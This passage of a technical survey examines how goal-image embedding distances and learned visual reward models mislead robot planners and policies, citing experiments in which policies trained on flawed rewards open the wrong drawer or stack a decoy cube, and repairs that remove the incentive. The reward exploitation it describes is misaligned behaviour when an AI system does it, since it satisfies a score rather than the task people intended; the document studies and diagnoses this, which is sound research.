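Researchers noticed years ago that distance to a goal image can give more weight to the robot than to the objects it is supposed to move. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, introduced LEXA, an agent that explores without rewards and later receives goals as images. LEXA trains a policy inside its world model instead of searching for a plan when it acts, but it also tries to minimize its distance to the goal image. In one version, the reward was the cosine similarity between the model's internal state and the state inferred from the goal image. Another version used temporal distance, a network's estimate of how many time steps separate two images.

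| Goals | Success with cosine similarity | Success with temporal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Body poses, two-legged walker | 73% | 37% |
| Body poses, four-legged robot | 56% | 31% |
| Robot arm with two blocks and two bins | 46% | 69% |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 6% | 38% |

Cosine similarity did better than temporal distance when the goal image contained only the robot's body, and much worse when the robot had to move objects. Mendonca and colleagues explain that a robot can easily match its own position to the goal image, so the policy concentrates on that and ignores the objects. Temporal distance gives the arm's position little weight because the arm can return to any pose within a few steps, while moving an object into place takes longer. The results in the four environments fit this explanation well, but success rates alone can't confirm it because they don't show how the failed scenes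 scored.

Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, give the same explanation for small objects. They trained an image-reconstructing world model on a task where an arm must reach a visible marker, and varied the marker's size. When the marker was less than 5 pixels across, the model represented its position badly and the policy failed. The training loss sums errors over pixels, so a small marker contributes little to it. When they gave the marker more weight in the loss, the agent could learn the task.

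Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*. They computed JEPA-WM's cost on nine simulated Meta-World tasks, placing the arm and the object independently so that no prediction was involved. In one scene, the object was on target and the hand was 5 cm from its position in the goal image. In the other, the hand was in the right position and the object was off target by the task's success threshold. The cost of the first scene was 2.6 to 14 times that of the second, depending on the task.

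Identifying a false match requires this comparison between a borderline failure and a success in which the arm stands a little to one side. A planner that minimizes this cost should prefer the failure. But the ratio doesn't show that a centimetre of arm movement adds more to the cost than a centimetre of object movement, because the two displacements can differ. If a task's threshold were 2 cm and cost grew with the square of displacement, the difference between 5 cm and 2 cm would alone account for a factor of 6.25.

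Sakib and colleagues found the same bias with DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, V-JEPA 2 and even raw pixels, although a linear probe could locate the object from the same features. Raw pixels involve no training, so much of the problem must come from comparing whole images. The goal image could also be to blame, because it specifies a particular arm pose that the person doesn't care about.

They then let the planner use the exact simulator in place of the learned model, which removes rollout error. The planner solved none of 72 episodes that required moving an object. When they kept the same cost but replaced the final goal image with a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration, it solved 65 of the 72. Matching the arm does no harm with these nearer goals, because an arm that follows the demonstrated poses also moves the object.

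Some of the 72 failures may come from the planner's short lookahead rather than from the embedding distance. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used an exact simulator and the true distances of the hand and objects from their targets. Success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away, because the planner looked only five steps ahead. From that far away, moving closer to the target doesn't always help reach it. The scenes with independently placed arms and objects are better evidence against the embedding distance, since they involve no search.

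The explanation also doesn't fit every task in which a planner leaves the object behind. On Push-T with goals 150 steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded in 5% of episodes and often parked the pusher while the block stayed where it was. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to the same bias toward the robot, but Bhosikar and colleagues measured that the block affects the embedding more than the pusher does on Push-T. It seems more likely there that the distance levels off when the block is far from its goal.

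The choice of goal image can make a test stricter. In the real-robot tasks of *RoboJEPA* (2026), which are grasping, lifting, and pick-and-place, the arm has the same pose in the starting and goal images. Only the object differs, so a planner can't make apparent progress by moving the arm into position. If the distance measure gives the arm too much weight, it favors plans that keep the arm still.

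### Stopping at a wall

Minimizing distance to a goal image can also lead a planner to the wrong place in navigation, where there is usually no object to neglect. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) tested LeWorldModel on distant goals in Two-Room with a limit of 50 actions, and LeWorldModel succeeded in 1.7% of cases. In a typical failure, the agent stopped near the wall between the rooms instead of going through the doorway.

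*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* argues that bad predictions, which could produce the same behaviour, don't explain it in this task. In a reproduction of LeWorldModel, predictions 75 steps ahead had 0.189 times the error of assuming nothing had moved, and the planner looked at most 25 steps ahead. Replacing the planner's objective without retraining anything raised success from 26% to 98% on goals 100 steps away. The original distance was also 4% smaller for a move across the dividing wall than for one that didn't cross it.

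Sakib and colleagues measured how quickly embedding distance becomes less useful as a guide farther from the goal. They linked recorded frames into a graph, picked states at various numbers of links from a goal, and compared two neighbours of each state. They counted how often the neighbour that was truly closer to the goal also had the closer embedding. Next to the goal, it almost always did. Six links away, it did 50% to 59% of the time in the navigation tasks, where guessing would score 50%. In one maze, accuracy fell as fast with V-JEPA 2 embeddings as with raw pixels. LeWorldModel's success rate in that maze was 50% for goals 50 steps away and 13% for goals 200 steps away. With double the planner's lookahead, the success rate for the farther goals was 12%.

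An agent gets stuck at a wall when every short plan from there scores worse than staying, as happened to the agents in Montezuma's Revenge. This isn't strictly a false match, because the goal still scores better than the place where the agent stopped. The distance measure causes the problem, so a more accurate world model would not fix it.

Two-Room also shows that both errors can occur with the same model on the same task. With the standard goals, Tian and colleagues found plans that got worse because the model predicted incorrectly. With distant goals, the embedding distance misleads the planner even when the predictions are good.

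Changing only the cost function has helped less in manipulation tasks. In *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, Jang and Ryoo (2026) identify three ways planning can fail: the embedding may lack the necessary information, the predictor may be inaccurate, or the cost function may not measure closeness to the goal. Their method addresses the third by computing distance only along directions of the embedding that change predictably in recorded trajectories. This raised success by up to 54.7 percentage points in the navigation tasks but did little for Push-T, Reacher and Cube. The cost function may still be at fault in those tasks, since the arm's pose may still dominate the directions the method keeps.

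### When the encoder drops the object

Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, found a case where the embedding left out the relevant objects. They built a pushing task with several small objects and trained LeWorldModel on it from scratch. The same design succeeded in 98% of Push-T trials but in only 3 of 1,200 trials on the new task, although a scripted controller that could read the simulator's state solved most of the new task.

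Their probes traced the failure to the encoder. A neural network used to recover the pusher's position from the embedding was off by 163 pixels on average, about the same as always guessing the middle of the distribution (165 pixels). Over 1,000 random action sequences, the predicted cost had a standard deviation of 0.1% of its mean, so the planner had almost no differences in cost to follow or exploit.

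Strohm and colleagues explain this by how little of the image changes when the robot acts. Random actions changed 0.37% of the image per step, compared with 0.64% in Push-T, because the pusher seldom hit anything. An encoder can then leave both the pusher and the objects out of its embeddings with little increase in training loss. Doubling the objects' radius did not help because they still rarely moved, and the model failed all 400 trials. A larger, faster pusher and lighter objects raised the share of the image that changed per step to 1.65% and the success rate to 53%.

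A pretrained encoder was not enough either. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the success rate on the original version was 4.8%. The original model's predictions were also poor, about as bad as copying the current embedding forward. No predictor can forecast the position of an object that the embedding doesn't contain, but anyone who looked only at rollout error might have blamed the predictor.

### Camera position and goal images on robot arms

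The errors are harder to separate with real robots, because nobody can restart the world from exactly the same state. *V-JEPA 2* lists three limitations of V-JEPA 2-AC, its version for planning robot actions, two of which concern prediction more than encoding.

The first is the position of the camera. The model receives commands to move the robot's hand in a given direction but no information about where the camera is, so it has to infer from a single view which way the hand will move in the picture. If it infers the wrong direction, it will predict the wrong scene, even if the encoder represents both scenes perfectly. The second is long tasks. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the robot has to look beyond immediate progress, and without intermediate goal images the planner would have to search much further ahead. The third is that someone has to supply a goal image.

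*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) compared latent distance with a learned score on a real robot arm, using the V-JEPA 2 encoder for both. In 100 trials across five tasks, the arm succeeded 60 times with latent distance and 85 times with the learned score. The two systems' predictors were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from replacing the distance.

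### Comparing the evidence for the two errors

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, come closest to separating how much each component contributes to failure on a robot arm, although in simulation. They started with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and its usual predictor, replaced the predictor while keeping the encoder and the distance, then replaced the representation and the distance too. The last system represents a scene as a set of regions and measures how far each region would have to move to match the goal image.

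| Task | Original system | New predictor | New predictor, representation and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Pick | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Rotate | 6 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Place | 0 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Total | 38 of 108 | 63 of 108 | 93 of 108 |

The new predictor added 25 successes and the remaining changes added 30, so both parts of the original system were at fault. The program also steered the first two systems with the target's true position until the hand was within 30 cm of it, help that the third did not need. As further evidence that the original distance was at fault, Wen and colleagues report that, in images the arm actually reached, its correlation with how far the hand was from its goal was only 0.35 to 0.53, depending on the camera. That evidence is less solid, because the range changed to between 0.10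 and 0.65 when they replaced only the predictor, so the correlation must depend partly on where the arm went.

There is better evidence that search exploits rollout error than that it exploits an encoder's false matches. Tian and colleagues tracked the predicted and actual costs of the same plans through the search, found what caused the failures on Wall, and largely removed them by correcting it. Nobody has tracked a planner toward an encoder's false match in comparable detail. There is good evidence that embedding distance often ranks scenes wrongly, but most of it comes from scenes that researchers arranged or recorded, or from agents that got stuck on the way. In the clearest case, a single decision about a cube, the planner chose an outcome that the encoder scored above a real success.

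## Robot policies trained against newer visual reward models

Many newer systems replace embedding similarity with a visual reward model, a network trained to judge whether a robot is succeeding. This model can learn from recordings of failure, which are rare among the captioned photographs used to train CLIP. It also processes the images and the instruction together, so a word like "middle" can affect how it interprets the picture. CLIP encodes image and text separately and compares them only by cosine similarity. If false matches came only from that crude comparison, a trained reward model should eliminate them.

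### How Robometer learns to score attempts

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, on more than a million recordings of robots and people handling objects. The trained model takes a series of camera frames and an instruction, and for each frame it estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete.

The training also uses pairs of recordings, and Robometer has to pick the one that better fulfils an instruction. The pairs come in three kinds:

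- a success and a failure at the same task
- recordings of two different tasks, where the one that does not match the instruction gets a target progress of zero
- a recording and a copy that runs partly backwards

The backwards copies address an error that Huang and colleagues found in CLIP-based rewards. Liang and colleagues measured how well the scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts in recordings from new scenes. On their scale, 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. Progress prediction alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts as well raised it to 0.64.

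Training Robometer on pairs of different tasks probably doesn't reliably teach it which of several similar objects an instruction names. Two recordings drawn from a million usually differ in the room, the robot and the action, so Robometer can tell them apart by those differences alone.

An earlier reward model, RoboReward, scores each attempt from 1 to 5. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that more accurate scores on recordings led to better reinforcement learning. But Liang and colleagues found that the model often gave the top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a real robot, training raised the success rate from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer, in 20 test trials each. The robot trained with Robometer also learned to stop moving the wrong object, so better training of the reward model fixed the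 problem in at least one setting.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested Robometer where the right and wrong objects look alike. In their simulated drawer task, the upper drawer starts partly open, and the robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The simulator records how far each drawer moves, and these distances are used to classify every attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. An attempt is a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.

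After the policy had learned from demonstrations, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning in 40 rounds of 126 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and the success probability it predicted for the last frame became the reward. Control runs used the same starting policy, learning algorithm and number of attempts, but the simulator supplied the reward, which was the distance the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm.

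Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points, based on the simulator's state in 512 test attempts per policy.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

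A robot trained with Robometer's success probability as the reward opened the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one. The published recipe did no better. It rewards predicted progress at each step and counts the task as finished once the success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues eventually did eight training runs with Robometer and eight control runs with the ground-truth reward. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in every Robometer run and by at most 4.1 points in any control run. Only the reward differed between the two groups, so it must have caused the larger increase.

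On a second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Most new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously failed in other ways. Across five runs, 189 attempts changed from other failures to wrong-object failures, while 302 changed from other failures to successes. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed from wrong-object failure to success. The robot got better at opening drawers in general.

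The policies behaved the same way on a physical robot arm. Luo and colleagues trained them in simulation, then ran them on the arm without further training, in 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two rewards differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Robometer's 6.7-point gain in success is less certain because its interval includes zero. The trials show that a habit learned in simulation can persist on real hardware. They don't show what training on the real robot would have done, but Robometer's scores for the real videos suggest the result would have been similar. In trials of the untrained policy, its average score was 0.59 for opening the wrong drawer,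 0.34 for success and 0.10 over all trials.

These rates don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use. Luo and colleagues chose a task with a tempting wrong object next to the right one, and the robot failed most of the time under every reward.

### How a good accuracy figure can hide the error

Before training on a reward model, people usually check that it separates successes from failures. Robometer passes this check on the drawer task, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. But when only wrong-object failures are compared with successes, the AUROC is 0.539, barely better than guessing.

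Both figures are correct. The AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs that the scores put in the right order, so the overall figure is an average weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object,

AUROC (all failures) = λ × AUROC (wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (other failures)

The 512 attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ = 72/424, or about 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, which gives

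0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to recognize. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The second layout came close to this, with an AUROC of 0.372 against wrong-object failures, worse than guessing, and 0.813 overall. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

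The overall figure depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A clumsy robot produces many obvious failures, which makes the reward model look accurate. As the robot improves, wrong-object failures make up a larger share of the failures, so the same reward model will look less accurate.

Monitoring the success rate during training does not reveal the problem either. Successes and wrong-object failures both score far above the average attempt, so the formula for KL-penalized training predicts that both will increase. Luo and colleagues checked this by reweighting the starting policy's 512 attempts according to the formula, with the strength of optimization set to match the rise in Robometer's score during training. The formula then predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Because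 they took the strength from the finished training runs, the close match is evidence that the formula can predict which outcomes become more common, but not how far training will go.

### Changing the drawer in the instruction

To find out why Robometer overrated the wrong drawer, Luo and colleagues scored the same images again with different instructions.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer |
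|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer clearly distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, its score for opening that drawer fell slightly, and its score for opening the middle one rose. RoboReward-8B made the same error. For the instruction "open the top drawer", it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 for opening the middle drawer and 4.83 for opening the top one.

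Distance may explain part of the difference between the columns, since a success required an opening of 54 mm and a wrong-object failure only 20 mm. But it can't explain why naming the top drawer didn't raise the score for opening it, because the images were the same.

Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP mixes up which object has which colour because of how it matches separate image and text embeddings. Robometer processes images and words together, but that is not enough to link a word to the right object. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on harder comparisons, in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

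### Three predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues also used their explanation to make predictions, because an explanation found after the fact could fit almost any result. In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lay nearby. Stacking the decoy counted as a wrong-object failure.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the decoy had to outscore the target, not just the average attempt, to become more common. By chance, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the lower of two starting spots, whichever red cube it was. This led to a prediction for each of three placements:

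- **Target in the upper spot, near-red decoy in the lower spot.** Stacking the decoy scored 0.67 and stacking the target 0.55, so wrong-object stacks should increase.
- **Target in the lower spot, near-red decoy in the upper spot.** Stacking the target scored 0.73 and stacking the decoy 0.52, so they should not increase.
- **Target in the upper spot, with a near-red decoy in some attempts and a blue one in others.** The blue cube scored only 0.17 from the lower spot. Because the policy makes the same choice of position for both decoys, the low scores for the blue cube should also steer it away from the near-red one.

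All three predictions held. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts in the first placement and reduced them from 18% to zero in each of the others. In the first placement, training on the ground truth removed them.

The contrast between the first two placements is especially convincing because they differ only in which cube is where. The third prediction was also risky. Applying the formula to each decoy separately would have predicted that the near-red decoy would gain on the target, but it disappeared.

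The method still needs some knowledge of the policy. In the second placement, the decoy scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34, so anyone using the rule from the drawer task, where a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, would have predicted an increase. Luo and colleagues got the comparison right because they had examined how the policy chose a cube.

With that knowledge, the check takes 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If there is no simulator, a person can label the outcomes from video. The check was correct in all nine of the study's full fine-tuning experiments, including seven where Luo and colleagues made the prediction in advance. All nine come from one team and two tasks, so it is too early to say how often the check would fail elsewhere.

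Training with Robometer raised success to 88% in the second placement, but the robot may have learned to take the cube from the lower spot rather than to look for the red one. Luo and colleagues tested each policy only in the placement it had trained on, where both behaviors produce the same result.

### A similarity reward in the same study

Luo and colleagues also tested LIV, the robotics encoder that Fu and colleagues had used. LIV provides the study's only plain similarity reward, (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the final image and the instruction.

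Luo and colleagues tested it in a more restricted form of training. The robot's policy generates actions from random noise, so the noise influences what the robot does. The researchers left the policy unchanged and trained only a selector, which chooses one of 24 fixed noise sequences for each attempt. The table combines four training runs on the stacking task with the blue decoy, each with 64 test attempts.

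| | Before training | Trained on LIV | Trained on the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked the red target | 32% | 6% | 88% |
| Stacked the blue decoy | 28% | 69% | 7% |
| Average cosine | −0.170 | −0.163 | −0.177 |

This is much clearer evidence of exploitation than most experiments with similarity rewards. The selectors trained on the ground truth usually completed the task, but their final images had a lower average cosine similarity than those from before training. The selectors trained on LIV usually stacked the wrong cube and had the highest average. World-model errors can't explain this, because LIV scored images of what had actually happened. A flat score can't explain it either, because training changed the robot's behaviour. However, the averages cover whole sets of attempts, so some of the difference may come from features other than the choice of cube.

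The cosines differ by only 0.014, but the selector's training rescales the rewards within each batch, so even a small difference can have a large effect if it is consistent.

LIV didn't always favour the wrong object. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, the same four training runs produced no clear increase in wrong-object stacks or in successes. None of six runs on the drawer task increased wrong-object failures. In four of those runs, however, the cosine rose by about 0.022 while other failures became more common and neither drawer-opening outcome clearly increased. Luo and colleagues do not describe these other failures, so they could include false matches of another kind, which a count of wrong-object failures would miss.

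The restricted training also made Robometer's errors easier to see. Across five drawer runs, the wrong-object rate rose from 18% to 83%, and success fell from 19% to 7%. These runs used the policy from the second layout, whose wrong-object failures scored higher than its successes. The selector could concentrate on the few highest-scoring noise sequences, which mostly opened the wrong drawer. Whether success rises or falls depends on the starting policy and the strength of the search as well as the reward model.

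### Rewards for an unfinished assembly

A general-purpose model with no robot training can fail more completely. In the nut-assembly experiment from *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Qwen3-VL supplied the reward. It received five frames and was supposed to output 1 if the nut was on its peg and 0 otherwise. The reward kept rising, but the robot never completed the assembly.

The model's answers on successful demonstrations help explain this. The researchers cut three demonstrations into clips that ended at different moments. The model gave a reward to 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, but to only 0.6% of those in which it was finished. At these rates, the robot could expect more reward for an unfinished assembly than for a finished one. The model sometimes gave a reward when the robot had only picked up the nut.

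The robot also had many opportunities to collect false rewards in this experiment, because the researchers queried the model after every step to make the effect easy to see. In their main experiments, they queried it once, at the end of each attempt. With that setup, the robot learned some of the tasks from the same model's rewards, though far less well than from ground-truth rewards.

Two other rewards, RoboReward and RoboCLIP, produced no meaningful success in those experiments. RoboCLIP compares the embedding of the robot's video with that of a demonstration. The paper does not report how the two rewards scored the robot's failures, so the results don't show that the robot exploited either reward. RoboReward was trained mainly on data from real robots, and the researchers suspect that it transferred poorly to simulated images. RoboCLIP's raw similarity scores were badly scaled, differing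 by up to a factor of 1,000 between successful recordings of the same task.

### Different scores for the same instruction

Rewording the instruction can also change a reward model's score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this on 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 paraphrased instructions. Each model scored a recording from 1 to 5 under several paraphrases. The table shows how often the same recording received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5).

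| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action reworded as goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

The general-purpose models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better. Larger models were not reliably better within the two model families that Jeung and colleagues compared. Training on robot recordings did seem to help, but RoboReward had an advantage because the benchmark uses recordings from the same collections as RoboReward's training data.

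Jeung and colleagues used each model to choose the best of 20 recorded attempts, rather than to train a policy, and measured how much worse its choice was than the best available one. Across 11 models, this loss correlated at 0.88 with the rate of contradictory scores. The two may share a cause, since a model that interprets the videos better should both choose better and give fewer contradictory scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provide some evidence against that explanation, because they had the same average error but very different losses (1.33 and 0.58 points).

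During training, the instruction usually stays the same, so an optimizer can't search for a wording that scores higher. The more likely danger is that someone happens to choose a wording that leads the reward model to score failures as successes.

Stable scores can also be a bad sign. A reward model that ignored the name of the object would give the same score under every paraphrase. RoboReward-8B is among the most stable models in this benchmark, yet in the drawer test its score hardly changed when "top" replaced "middle". Jacobsen and colleagues described this excessive invariance in image classifiers. A paraphrase test therefore needs a companion test that changes the required outcome with only a small change in wording.

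### When a trained judge did help

Some robots have improved a great deal with trained reward models. In *VLAW*, average success on five real-robot tasks rose from 46% to 87% over two rounds of training. One task was to stack one coloured block on another with four colours on the table, so the robot could have chosen the wrong block. It succeeded in 92% of 50 trials, which means that at most four trials failed for that reason.

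The judge had a smaller role there than in the drawer experiments. People labelled the robot's real attempts as successes or failures, and the researchers fine-tuned the judge on some of those labels. They then used the judge only to filter attempts generated by a world model, keeping those good enough for the robot to imitate. Training on the successful real attempts, without the judge or the world model, already raised average success to 75%. The policy also never received a score to maximize, so it had less opportunity to learn behavior that the judge overrated.

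The kind of object probably matters too. Robometer scored the blue decoy far below the red target, and training on its rewards did not increase blue stacks in any of Luo and colleagues' experiments. Robometer had trouble with near-identical reds and with position words such as "middle" and "top". Liang and colleagues' robot may have learned to leave the wrong object alone because the objects in its task were easier to tell apart.

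### How much of this applies to embedding similarity

The explanation for the growth of wrong-object failures applies to any reward, because it depends only on how each outcome scores and which outcomes the policy can trade for one another. The AUROC calculation also applies to any reward. For example, a CLIP reward that separates kneeling from lying on the floor could still score a crouch as high as a kneel, with little effect on its overall accuracy.

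The specific errors carry over less well. If a trained reward model confuses two drawers, a plain cosine does not necessarily do worse, even though its encoder learned from less relevant data. LIV did not increase wrong-object failures on the drawer task, and Robometer did not increase blue stacks, although LIV did. Because different models make different errors, the error rates of trained reward models can't be used to predict those of a particular encoder.

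A goal picture of the open middle drawer shows which drawer the person means, so the robot doesn't depend on a model to interpret the word "middle". But the distance between embeddings could still change more with the arm than with the drawer, as Sakib and colleagues found for other objects. Researchers could use Luo and colleagues' check here with little change, scoring the untrained policy's attempts by their distance to the goal picture and testing whether opening the wrong drawer brings the scene closer than an average attempt does.

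## Experiments that repair the encoder or the score

If a blind spot causes a failure, removing the blind spot should remove the failure. A repair can therefore test an explanation as well as improve a robot, as long as it changes little else. Some experiments described earlier worked this way. Realistic textures helped a humanoid learn to kneel, video from several cameras (MVR) helped one learn to run, and the round-trip check steered planners away from plans that the world model mispredicts. But many repairs change several things at once, so we can't tell from a higher success rate which change was responsible.

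### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues ran the clearest test. Their robot had learned to open the wrong drawer because Robometer scored those attempts well above average. If the score came from seeing the wrong drawer move, hiding that movement should remove the incentive, so they rendered each attempt again without showing that movement before Robometer scored it.

1. During the attempt, the simulator stores its state at each of the eight frames that Robometer will receive.
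2. Afterwards, the program restores each state and returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. For "open the middle drawer", these objects are the upper and lower drawers.
3. The robot and the named object stay where the attempt left them.
4. The program renders the eight frames again, and Robometer scores them with the same instruction.

This lowered the average score for opening the wrong drawer in the starting policy's attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, which is below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. The average for successes barely changed (0.64 to 0.61). Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would no longer make wrong-object failures more common.

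The table shows the outcomes on the drawer task before and after training with various rewards.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| Robometer, scene rendered again without changes | 28% | 26% |
| Robometer, unnamed objects put back | 31% | 16% |
| Robometer, zero if an unnamed object moved | 5% | 6% |
| Ground truth from the simulator | 31% | 16% |

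With the unnamed objects put back, wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 percentage points instead of 10.9, and success rose by 14.1 points instead of 10.2. Both changes are about the same as with the ground-truth reward. Rendering the scene again without resetting the objects made no difference, so the improvement came from the reset.

A simpler rule set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. It failed badly because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer that far and so received no reward.

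The repair also worked for stacking, in the placement where training on Robometer's original scores had raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the decoy cube put back, three training runs each ended with no wrong-object stacks in 128 test attempts, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

This is strong evidence of a cause, because the reward model, starting policy, learning algorithm and amount of training all stayed the same. But the repair did not improve Robometer's ability to identify the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues also tried to extract that information from the model by subtracting its score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer". The difference was 0.68 − 0.75 = −0.07 for successes and 0.62 − 0.60 = +0.02 for wrong-object failures, so the failures scored higher.

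The reset also hides side effects. A robot that opens both drawers gets full credit, because Robometer's input never shows the upper one open. This did little harm here. The share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer, whether or not they also succeeded, rose by 4.7 points, compared with 5.0 for the ground-truth reward and 15.7 for the original Robometer reward. Hidden side effects would matter more if something fragile were next to the target.

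To render a scene again with some objects moved, a program needs every object's position and a way to redraw the scene. A simulator provides these, but a camera pointed at a real robot does not. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by training the policies entirely in simulation and then running them on the physical arm, where they no longer needed a reward. In 120 trials, these policies opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer scores, and succeeded about as often (18.3% and 17.5%). The trials with the repaired reward took place after the others, so a change in the setup could explain part of the difference. The experiment also does not show how to use the method for training on a real robot, which would require tracking the objects and editing the camera images.

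A different repair supports the same explanation. On the second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues trained policies with a success classifier learned from the simulator's outcome labels. The classifier gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave nearly the same result, so adding Robometer had no measurable benefit.

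### Comparing the goal with a neutral description

Some repairs leave the encoder and the images alone and change how a program turns embeddings into a reward. In goal-baseline regularization, Rocamonde and colleagues add a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the picture, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The reward is

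R = 1 − ½ ‖ α proj_L(s) + (1 − α) s − g ‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on the line nearest to s, and α sets the strength of the correction. When α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. When α = 1, only the picture's position along the line counts. If t is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal, that position is

t = ½ + (s · g − s · b) / ‖g − b‖²

and the reward becomes 1 − ½ (1 − t)² ‖g − b‖². It depends only on how much better the picture matches the goal sentence than the baseline sentence. Anything that makes the picture look more like a humanoid robot in general raises both cosines equally and earns nothing.

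Suppose the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so ‖g − b‖² = 0.2. Suppose also that a picture of the humanoid standing matches both sentences better than a picture of it kneeling does.

| | Kneeling | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Cosine with "a humanoid robot" | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Position on the line, t | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Reward with α = 0 | 0.280 | 0.290 |
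| Reward with α = 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.804 |
| Reward with α = 1 | 0.991 | 0.975 |

The plain cosine rewards standing more. With these numbers, kneeling earns more once α exceeds about 0.22.

The correction can't remove a false match that differs from the baseline in the same way as the goal. A crouching humanoid, for example, may match "kneeling" better than it matches the neutral sentence. The line may also leave out something that matters to the task, which is why Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune. They found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

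There is little evidence that the correction improves behaviour. In MountainCar with realistic textures, it made the reward follow the slope of the hill more closely. For kneeling, it brought CLIP's scores closer to a person's labels, especially with the smaller encoders. But the main humanoid experiments did not use it, and the largest encoder already taught kneeling perfectly, so the correction could not have improved that result. The three smaller encoders, which failed to teach kneeling, would have made a better test. If the correction had let one of them succeed, that would have been good evidence that irrelevant parts of the embedding had caused the failure.

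### Paying once, and paying less for common matches

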